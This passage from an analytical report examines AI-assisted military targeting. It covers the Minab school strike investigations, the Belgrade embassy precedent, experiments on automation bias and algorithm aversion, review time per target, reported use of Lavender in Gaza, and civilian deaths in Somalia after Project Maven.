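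The two camps partly agree. Albergotti accepts that automation could lead to deadly errors on a large scale, and quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, on the danger of "short-circuiting critical human review". They disagree about facts that the military might be able to establish from its own logs: whether Maven proposed or ranked this target, whether the display gave the age of the record, how long reviewers had the file open and who dismissed the warning.

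### The Pentagon's inquiry and the UN report

Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which supported reports of American responsibility, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In March the Pentagon began a separate investigation under a general from outside Central Command. The investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike and sent their findings to Central Command in April.

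The third stage of a damage assessment is a full review of the intelligence, usually by the DIA. This stage is the most likely to explain how a record stayed wrong for so long, but military leaders had not ordered it as of early July, according to three sources cited in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026). One source said the review could not run at the same time as the outside general's investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Both sources are anonymous, and both explanations could be true.

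Central Command also "locked down" the interviews so that only a few officers could read them, CNN's sources said. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews. If the sources are right, the military handled the lessons of the strike much as it had handled the analyst's discovery of the school.

On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 18 September, the Department of Defense said the investigation was still ongoing and it had nothing to announce (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the department took responsibility and gave details in less than a month. An official told CNN that the Minab inquiry needed longer because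 the layers of mistakes went back years. That is a fair reason for a late final report, but it does not explain why the Pentagon has announced no interim changes, such as a ban on using records above a certain age. Commanders may have made such changes in secret.

The UN mission's September report, A/HRC/63/61, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. Shalev quotes the mission as calling the crime "launching an indiscriminate attack resulting in loss of life or injury to civilians". The mission also examined an American strike on the same day that hit a sports complex and homes in the city of Lamerd, killing 22 civilians.

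Accounts agree that the mission found the Minab attack indiscriminate, but they differ on how it classified the Lamerd attack. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Yeung and Global Issues, 2026) reports that the mission called both attacks indiscriminate. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), a legal analysis, says the mission found Minab indiscriminate because of a reckless failure to verify the target, and Lamerd disproportionate. The difference is small because the main treaty on the subject, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, lists disproportionate attacks as one type of indiscriminate attack.

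Human Rights Watch explains that a serious violation of the laws of war is a war crime only if the person responsible acted deliberately or recklessly. For Minab, the main question is recklessness. An officer who had no reason to doubt the target record made a mistake, but one who saw a warning that it was years out of date and approved the strike without a check is in a much weaker legal position. CNN's report on the ignored alerts therefore matters to the legal case, though it relies on three unnamed sources.

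Iran refused the mission free access to the country and answered only about a quarter of its requests for information. The US government did not answer three letters, and a State Department official dismissed the report as not credible. Rona is sympathetic to much of the report but thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases itself, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

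### Belgrade, 1999

Long before Maven, American forces bombed the wrong building because of an outdated database. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Officers had used a flawed method to locate it from its street address. None of the databases they used to validate the target had the embassy's correct location, although the embassy had moved several years earlier.

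In the Belgrade strike, the officers had the wrong location for a real military target, while in Minab they apparently had the location right but were mistaken about what stood there. In both cases, the reviewers relied on databases that lacked crucial information about the site. The Belgrade case shows that this kind of failure can happen without AI, and that the United States had known about the danger for more than 25 years.

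### Rules for old records

Every target record should carry an expiry date, counted from the day someone last confirmed what the building was used for. Later corrections to the coordinates or spelling should not extend it. If 1 per cent of the buildings on a target list change use each year, about 96 of every 1,000 records left unchecked for ten years will be wrong. A two-year limit would keep that number to about 20 at most, and a six-month limit to about 5. Real rates of change vary by place, and a force can estimate them by rechecking a random sample. Buildings near homes or on the edge of a base need shorter limits than an isolated radar station.

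The targeting system should block an expired record from reaching the staff who assign weapons until an analyst has entered a new check. The alerts in the Pentagon's databases evidently allowed people to proceed, and people soon stop noticing an alert that appears on a large share of records. Commanders would still need a way to override the block in real emergencies, such as when missiles are being fired from a building. The system should then require a senior officer's name and a written reason, and report the number of overrides to someone outside the targeting staff. Hundreds of overrides on the first day of a war would mean that the block is no longer working.

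The check needs new evidence. An analyst should look at a recent image and at least one source that does not derive from the old record, such as a public map or a school directory. Software that compares images should start from the image used for the original record, however old, because a comparison with last year's image will miss a wall built ten years ago. Language models could check thousands of sites at once against local websites and directories. An analyst would have to confirm the results, since an enemy could invent a school to protect a barracks.

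Linking the databases would address the failure that the Minab evidence shows most specifically. When any analyst marks a building as a school, the system should suspend every target record that overlaps it until someone resolves the conflict. It should match records by area, because a search for the school's name would not find a record filed under the name of the base. Agencies that want to keep their sources secret could share only the location and a note that the site may be protected. The databases should have the same two-way link to the no-strike list.

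Auditors can test both the review process and the records before a war. They could plant records of known schools and hospitals, under military names, in a copy of the target database and count how many pass every review. They could also draw 300 real records at random and investigate each one thoroughly. If none is wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of all the records are wrong. If several are wrong, commanders can estimate how many of the rest are too.

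When a strike reveals one outdated record, the force should immediately suspend all other records of similar age from the same source. To do that, it has to tell the people still choosing targets what went wrong. One of CNN's sources said officials knew "within days" that old information had caused the strike on the school, while American forces were still hitting hundreds of targets a day.

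## Reviewing a machine's recommendation: what experiments show

Tests, source records and expiry dates all let some errors through, and armed forces count on a human reviewer to catch the rest. Researchers have studied how well people do this by giving volunteers advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. The results conflict. In one pair of experiments, people usually abandoned their own answer when a robot disagreed. In a study of Australian trainee officers, on-screen labels imitating those of an AI system made no measurable difference.

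### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Researchers call the two forms of automation bias errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission by confirming a classifier's label of "launcher" on a crane lorry, and an error of omission by overlooking a launcher in plain view because the classifier drew no box around it.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An analyst who dismisses a machine's correct identification of a launcher may leave the launcher able to fire.

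Agreeing with a machine counts as bias only if people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, which is hard to establish after an accident. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the *Vincennes* as a case of aversion, in which the crew rejected correct output from Aegis. But the Navy's investigators found that the crew had misread or misheard the data, which is different from distrusting it. In an experiment, researchers know whether the advice was right and can compare a person's answers before and after receiving it.

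### How much a reviewer can fix

Of the 59 alerts in the earlier launcher example, 9 are correct and about 50 are false. A reviewer who checks all of them and rejects 80 per cent of the false ones will pass about 10 false alerts. If the reviewer rejects only 20 per cent, about 40 will pass.

| What the reviewer does | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are right |
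|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Rejects 20% of false alerts | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| Rejects 80% of false alerts | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Rejects 80% of false alerts and a third of correct ones | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Rejects 80% of all alerts at random | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

The better reviewer spares 30 vehicles, but more than half of the approvals are still wrong. For nine approvals in ten to be right, the reviewer would have to reject 98 per cent of the false alerts and none of the correct ones. The bottom row shows that general suspicion, without the ability to tell a launcher from a lorry, reduces the number of approvals but leaves the same share of them wrong.

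### Identifying aircraft with good and bad advice

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's.

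After five practice rounds, respondents had ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these, they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change it. The survey attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

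Reliance on the AI varied with how much people knew about AI. People with the least background were slightly averse to it, those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The result for the most knowledgeable group is the least certain and may not apply to real experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

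Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft in practice. The West Point study tested this claim. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Army's academy did the same task for a tiny amount of course credit. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

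The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

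The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young members of the public treated both alike. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated, and suggest that military education and training with AI may be the reason.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. People were not randomly assigned to be cadets or members of the public. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI widely known, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

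Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high, because the number of rounds in the analysis suggests that it includes many in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to reject. Kahn and colleagues also warn that people may have kept an answer because they trusted their own judgement rather than because they distrusted the machine.

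### Simulated drone strikes

People followed bad advice far more often in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a rapid series of eight grey images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

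The robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its opinion was worthless. It had introduced itself as fallible, but participants didn't know that its answers were random and never learned which decisions had been right.

| | University sample (135 people) | Online sample (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
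| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

By the end, the online group did worse than chance when the robot disagreed with them. A humanlike appearance made little difference. People still changed their minds in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

Many participants may have reasoned sensibly from a false belief. In the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Suppose a person who is right 72 per cent of the time believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. When the two disagree, the chance that the robot is right is:

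(0.80 × 0.28) ÷ (0.80 × 0.28 + 0.20 × 0.72) ≈ 61 per cent

Anyone who believed this would be right to switch. The error was believing that the robot had skill nobody had demonstrated. A real operator makes the same error by assuming that a targeting system works as well in a new country as it did in its tests.

The experiments by Holbrook and colleagues show how far people can defer to a machine when they are unsure and cannot check its recommendation. The results cannot be used to predict how often trained analysts would defer, because the participants were students and online volunteers, and the researchers did not design the task to copy military target identification.

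### AI labels and Australian trainee officers

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people could check the labels on a video against what they saw. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in the role of a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled weapon. A stranger appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone, and the trainee clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips had correct labels of the kind that object-recognition software produces, some had wrong labels and some had none.

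The labels had no statistically significant effect. In clear footage, trainees made the right choice about 79 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78 per cent with none and 76 per cent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for a second group. The labels still made no significant difference, although more trainees in this group said the labels had affected them.

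Most of the mistakes involved one object, an oddly shaped camera. The researchers' statistical model put the chance of a right decision at about 94 per cent when a man in uniform held a rifle, but at 32 per cent when he held the camera, which means that most trainees would have shot him. According to another passage in the same paper, trainees did better when the right choice was to hold fire, which is hard to reconcile with this estimate. A correct label should have helped most with an unfamiliar object like the camera.

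In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the trainees paid so little attention to the labels. The briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, and people may prefer what they can see for themselves to second-hand information. Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Ignoring the labels was reasonable, since wrong ones were about as common as correct ones.

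The study is too small to show that labels have no effect. Only 27 people saw the blurred clips, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, good or bad. For one set of those clips, the modelled chance of a right decision was 87 per cent with wrong labels and 70 per cent with no labels. Wrong labels are unlikely to improve decisions, and the difference was not statistically significant, but its size shows how much the results varied by chance.

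### Advice from machines and from people

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the two experiments closest to real targeting, in which 2,015 serving members of the Israeli military used a replica of an AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support* in August, the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would put many civilians at risk. Adding explanations to the recommendations reduced the aversion.

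Shereshevsky (2026) summarises what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but the difference disappeared when participants received more detail. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky notes that this is one study with clear limitations, and uses it to argue that legal scholars too often assume people will approve whatever a machine recommends.

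The result seriously challenges that assumption, but it shows how willing participants were to approve strikes, not how accurate their decisions were. Their reluctance to accept the software's recommendations was good judgement if those recommendations were worse than the officers', but if they were equally good, the participants were biased against the machine or in favour of their colleagues. Explanations that make people more willing to approve strikes are an improvement only when the strikes are justified, and would do harm if they persuaded people to approve a wrong target.

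Other experiments found little difference between human and machine advisers. In the West Point study, cadets changed their answers about equally often whether the advice came from a human or a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then asked them how they would trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in a hypothetical war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49 per cent of the cadets with a robot adviser and 48 per cent of those with a human adviser changed their answers. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite.

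That question has no agreed right answer, and some cadets may have changed their answers because the survey kept inviting them to reconsider. Still, the result suggests that part of what people call automation bias is ordinary openness to advice, which would remain if a colleague replaced the machine.

### Why the results differ

Three of the experiments had right answers, which makes them easier to compare.

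| Study | Time to decide | What people could check | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 7 or 10 seconds | The picture, against a guide | Followed about 8% of the time |
| Holbrook and colleagues | No limit | Only their memory | Most people gave way to a random robot |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | About 20 seconds | The video itself | None detected |

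The ability to check the advice explains more of this pattern than time pressure does. Holbrook's participants could deliberate for as long as they liked, but they deferred the most. Those who kept their first answer had been about 66 per cent confident in it, compared with about 49 per cent for those who changed it. An analyst with a sharp image can check the advice, as the Australian trainees could. A commander who sees a label, a coordinate and a summary has much less to check, and is closer to Holbrook's participants.

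Expertise helps because it lets people check more. A trained person can find evidence in a picture where a novice would find none. This ability, along with their knowledge of AI, probably explains some of the cadets' advantage over the public.

High stakes do not reliably make people doubt a machine. The Israeli personnel became more reluctant when civilians were at risk. Holbrook's participants also took the task seriously, and they changed their answer less often when they had first identified the target as civilian, but they still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. Because their caution was about killing, it would not protect against software that wrongly classified an enemy as a civilian.

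None of these tasks involved real deaths, a waiting commander, or a night shift spent reviewing 200 targets, and such features of real work could matter a great deal. The advice in the three experiments was right only about half the time, whereas a useful system is right much more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct labels has less reason to look hard at the next one. The cadets' low error rate may therefore not last through months of work with a good system.

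The West Point study also could not test errors of omission, since respondents without a recommendation had no chance to revise their answers. Participants in the other experiments knew where to look, too, so none of the experiments measured whether an analyst notices a launcher that the software missed.

### Remedies

Asking people to judge before they see the advice is a popular safeguard, but experiments show its limits. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before seeing the robot's opinion, and most still reversed their answer. The experiment had no group that saw the robot's opinion first, so it cannot show whether deciding first helped. The practice also has the benefit of leaving a record. If the system stores both answers, a force can count how many changes corrected a mistake and how many introduced one. It can also send disagreements to another analyst who has seen neither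 answer, so that nobody has to settle them by deferring.

Displays of uncertainty help only if people use them and the figures are accurate. The cadets responded to the description of how well tested an adviser was, while young members of the public did not, so reviewers may need some training. But in the experiment that description was unrelated to how often the advice was right, and the cadets relied on it anyway. Confidence scores as inflated as those in the Air Force's missile experiment would mislead careful reviewers more than careless ones.

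According to research by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make users engage with the advice and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a targeting system, that means showing the reviewer the image, its date and the features that point away from "launcher", rather than a paragraph on why the algorithm is confident, which gives the reviewer nothing to verify.

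The West Point comparison indirectly supports training people on how the system fails. A one-hour introduction could lead to over-reliance, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much. The Australian trainees show the opposite danger, and a course made up entirely of spectacular failures could teach people to ignore a system that is usually right. Trainees need to see errors about as often as they occur, and to learn the conditions in which they cluster, such as snow, unusual vehicles or a new sensor angle. The first sessions need particular care, because early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

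The same report describes "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff over-rely on AI. In a targeting unit, a supervisor could slip known false alerts into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. Bengio and colleagues propose the drills but give no measurement of their effect on performance. The drills are easier to defend as a way of measuring reliance, because they show what share of false alerts a reviewer catches, which is the figure the launcher example depends on.

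A drill, like a classifier's test, needs enough cases, and 20 planted errors are too few to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. The unit should also plant correct alerts that look doubtful, or reviewers can score well by rejecting everything. It should include images with launchers the software hasn't flagged, to test whether reviewers miss them too. Every planted case must carry a hidden mark that prevents the software from passing it to anyone who assigns weapons.

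Requiring reasons may make people think more slowly, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which deliberate thinking counteracted mental shortcuts. The requirement also makes a named person responsible. This matters if people defer to the machine partly to spread the blame, which Dobos and colleagues call moral buffering.

Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. A form that requires a written justification for every rejection, but allows approval with one click, would create the same problem. Approval should take at least as much work as rejection. For instance, the form could require reviewers to mark the feature in the image that identifies the launcher before approving, which is harder to fake than typing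 "confirmed by AI and imagery".

On this evidence, a force should start by planting known errors among the machine's recommendations and recording reviewers' own answers before they see what the machine recommends, because it can use both to measure whether other changes work. It could then test different displays, training courses and review forms on randomly chosen teams and keep those that help reviewers reject more false alerts without also rejecting correct ones.

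### Losing skill through long use

Reviewers who mostly agree with a machine may also become worse at catching errors. The clearest measurement comes from medicine. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the centres introduced AI assistance to 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

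The drop was 6 percentage points, or roughly a fifth of the original rate, though Bengio and colleagues report it as about 6 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, at 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study did not assign patients or periods at random, so a change in the kind of patients could explain part of the drop. Even so, a drop of that size among experienced doctors within months is a reason for armed forces to measure whether their analysts show a similar one.

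People can also learn a machine's particular mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which participants who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. They also extended the bias to ambiguous cases. An analyst who spends a year confirming a classifier's labels might learn to see fuel tankers as launchers, and could then no longer serve as an independent check on that classifier.

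Dobos and colleagues raise a broader worry, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Soldiers who leave hard decisions to software may lose the ability to weigh them without it. Their experiment was too short to test this, and the claim is still inferred from how other skills fade.

To address all three concerns, analysts could label a random share of images each week without seeing the software's answer, and the unit could track their accuracy over time. This would maintain their skill, reveal any decline and produce fresh examples for testing the classifier. It would also take some of the time that the force bought the software to save. Without this practice, a unit will not find out how much skill its analysts have lost until the system fails or an enemy jams it.

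### Telling real review from routine approval

The approval rate is the easiest figure for a supervisor to collect, but it means little unless the supervisor also knows how accurate the recommendations are. In the launcher example, a reviewer who approves 95 per cent of the 59 alerts must be approving at least 47 false ones. If earlier checks had removed enough false alerts that 95 per cent of the list was correct, a perfect reviewer would also approve 95 per cent. A supervisor therefore needs cases with known answers, either planted ones or real alerts that someone later investigated in full.

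A person's work patterns can also indicate whether they are really reviewing the machine's recommendations. Someone who is will usually take longer over a blurred image than a sharp one, open the original picture, and reject more alerts when the weather is bad or the sensor is new. Someone who spends the same few seconds on each case, or approves without opening the image, is probably relying on the label. A supervisor should investigate further before drawing conclusions from these signs, because an expert can recognise some targets at a glance, and staff who know that the software times them can wait before clicking.

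A stronger test is to show reviewers the same kind of image with and without the software's label. Suppose they identify 90 per cent of launchers either way, but mistake 10 per cent of lorries for launchers without a label and 60 per cent when the label wrongly reads "launcher". These reviewers can usually recognise a lorry but often defer to the label, whereas reviewers who made as many mistakes without it would need training in recognition.

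The supervisor should also pick a few recent approvals, hide the recommendation, and ask the reviewers what in the image pointed to a launcher, what else it could have been, and which source was independent of the software. A reviewer who examined the case will usually have an answer, even if it is wrong.

The supervisor should track what happens to rejected targets. If a rejected target goes back into the queue until another reviewer approves it, a careful reviewer only delays the strike. If 10 reviewers each independently reject 80 per cent of false alerts, a false target shown to them in turn has an 89 per cent chance of being approved by at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The rejection and its reason should stay attached to the target, and only new evidence should reopen the case.

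## Setting the pace and number of approvals

Skilled reviewers with a good display still need time to check a target. A commander who sets the number of strikes also decides, perhaps without meaning to, how long each review can last:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × 60 ÷ targets per hour

American forces struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Ten reviewers sharing that many targets and working for 24 hours without rest would have 14.4 minutes for each, including any time for legal review and for estimating damage to nearby buildings. If they worked 12-hour shifts, only five would be on duty at once, and the time would fall to 7.2 minutes.

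| Targets per day | Ten reviewers always on duty | Ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 300 | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 500 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 24,000 | 36 seconds | 18 seconds |

The highest figure is 1,000 "targeting decisions" an hour. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Whitworth, the former NGA director, said Maven could make that many. His count included dismissed targets as well as chosen ones, so it is not a rate of strikes.

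When reviews are short, even competent reviewers miss errors because they drop the slowest checks first. Suppose a full review takes 30 minutes: 5 to study a recent image, 5 to check the age of the record, 10 to find an independent source and 10 to work out who is nearby. A reviewer with 14.4 minutes can study the image, check the record's age and begin looking for another source. If only that source would reveal the error, even the best reviewer will miss it. Reviewers who insist on the full half hour will finish 480 targets in the day, and commanders will be asking for the 520 still waiting.

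Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in an interview replayed by Democracy Now! that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. He said one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If 50 people worked 60 hours a week for 26 weeks, they spent 78 hours on each target. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would spend about five minutes on each. Sankar was promoting a product, and much of the old work was probably copying and formatting. But five minutes is too short for the 30-minute review described above, so someone else would have to do most of it.

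Fewer people may now be in a position to do so. In an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson says that people were involved at six points in the decision cycle Maven's developers used in 2023 and 2024, and that computers were replacing them at three. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

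### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have given the most detailed public accounts of fast approval, describing the air campaign in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The research institute IEMed (2025) describes three Israeli systems. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, helps build files on fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender does the same for people. Fire Factory, which Israel first used in combat in 2021, helps plan air strikes.

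The claims about Lavender come from unnamed officers who spoke to the Israel-based magazine +972. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics of militants they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list at one point held as many as 37,000 names. The officers said they spent seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although the military knew that Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate. Fortune could not verify the sources. Airwars quotes one of them, who spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Common Dreams, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. The Conversation adds that another system called Where's Daddy? reportedly alerted the military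 when a listed man returned home, often to his family.

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who were not militants. The 10 per cent can hardly be the share of all civilians whom Lavender wrongly listed, because a tenth of a population of about two million is some 200,000 people, far more than the list contained. Checking that the target is a man catches an error only when the person listed is a woman. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

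Lack of time does not fully explain such short checks. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target handled "dozens" a day, and 60 checks of that length take only 20 minutes. Fifty analysts working ten-hour days could have spent 15 minutes on each of the 37,000 names and finished in under three weeks. The sources said they also hurried because they considered most people on the list unimportant. If their account is accurate, commanders could have had longer reviews but did not ask for them.

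People also chose how long the list would be. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, cites the sources' claim that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, widened Lavender's search parameters in the first weeks of the war. Looser criteria add people who resemble known militants less closely, so the share of wrong names usually rises with the total.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this picture, telling The Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". An article by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, presents such tools as support for intelligence analysis. A military spokesman has said that analysts must do their own analysis, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target. An Israeli intelligence official gave The Jerusalem Post a similar account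 of the Gospel, saying that its recommendations enter the "target bank" only after an analyst has vetted and approved them. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic cited by Elliott, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject the machine's proposals.

Elliott thinks both sides may be right, with the military describing how the process should work and the officers describing what happened in the first weeks. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it. Elliott also notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of Israel's digital tools use faulty data and inexact approximations, but its summary, *Gaza*, acknowledges that the organization could not document when and where the military used them, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ,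 warned in The National (2024) against hasty conclusions because Israel had given no independent access. He added that if things were going wrong, the fault lay in the rules people had set rather than in malfunctioning machines. The reported facts fit that view, since people chose the search criteria and accepted the error rate and the brief checks.

The IDF's own figures are firmer evidence of the pace. It announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time, based on Mimran's estimate that the responsible command had at most 50. Each lawyer would then have had nearly 17 minutes per target, which Elliott doubts was enough for diligent review. It may have been enough time to review a rocket site that analysts had watched for months, but not a family home.

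Cox, a former military lawyer, objected to this reasoning in a comment under Elliott's article. Cox wrote that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target, that doing so is often impossible in large-scale combat, and that Elliott relied too readily on anonymous sources. These are fair points, but Cox also recalled several times when a lawyer's concerns had stopped a strike that would undoubtedly have killed civilians, so skipping the review can lead to civilian deaths even when it is lawful.

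In the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, Israeli personnel were wary of the software's recommendations. But the experiments could not reproduce the anger and the pressure to produce targets that officers felt in the first weeks of the war.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The United States began using Maven in Somalia in December 2017. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) used Airwars's records of strikes attributed to American forces to compare the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

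| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The increase in deaths per strike is less certain, because a few very deadly strikes can shift the average. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

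Rule changes make it hard to attribute either increase to Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This removed the requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not hurt noncombatants, according to The Intercept (2020). The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that American forces could now kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas for most of the Obama presidency a suspect also had to threaten the United States. The directive also required less coordination between agencies, and the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

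The surge in strikes began before Maven arrived. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) counts 34 reported strikes between the directive and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018. Shabibi's "before" period therefore includes about nine months under the looser rules.

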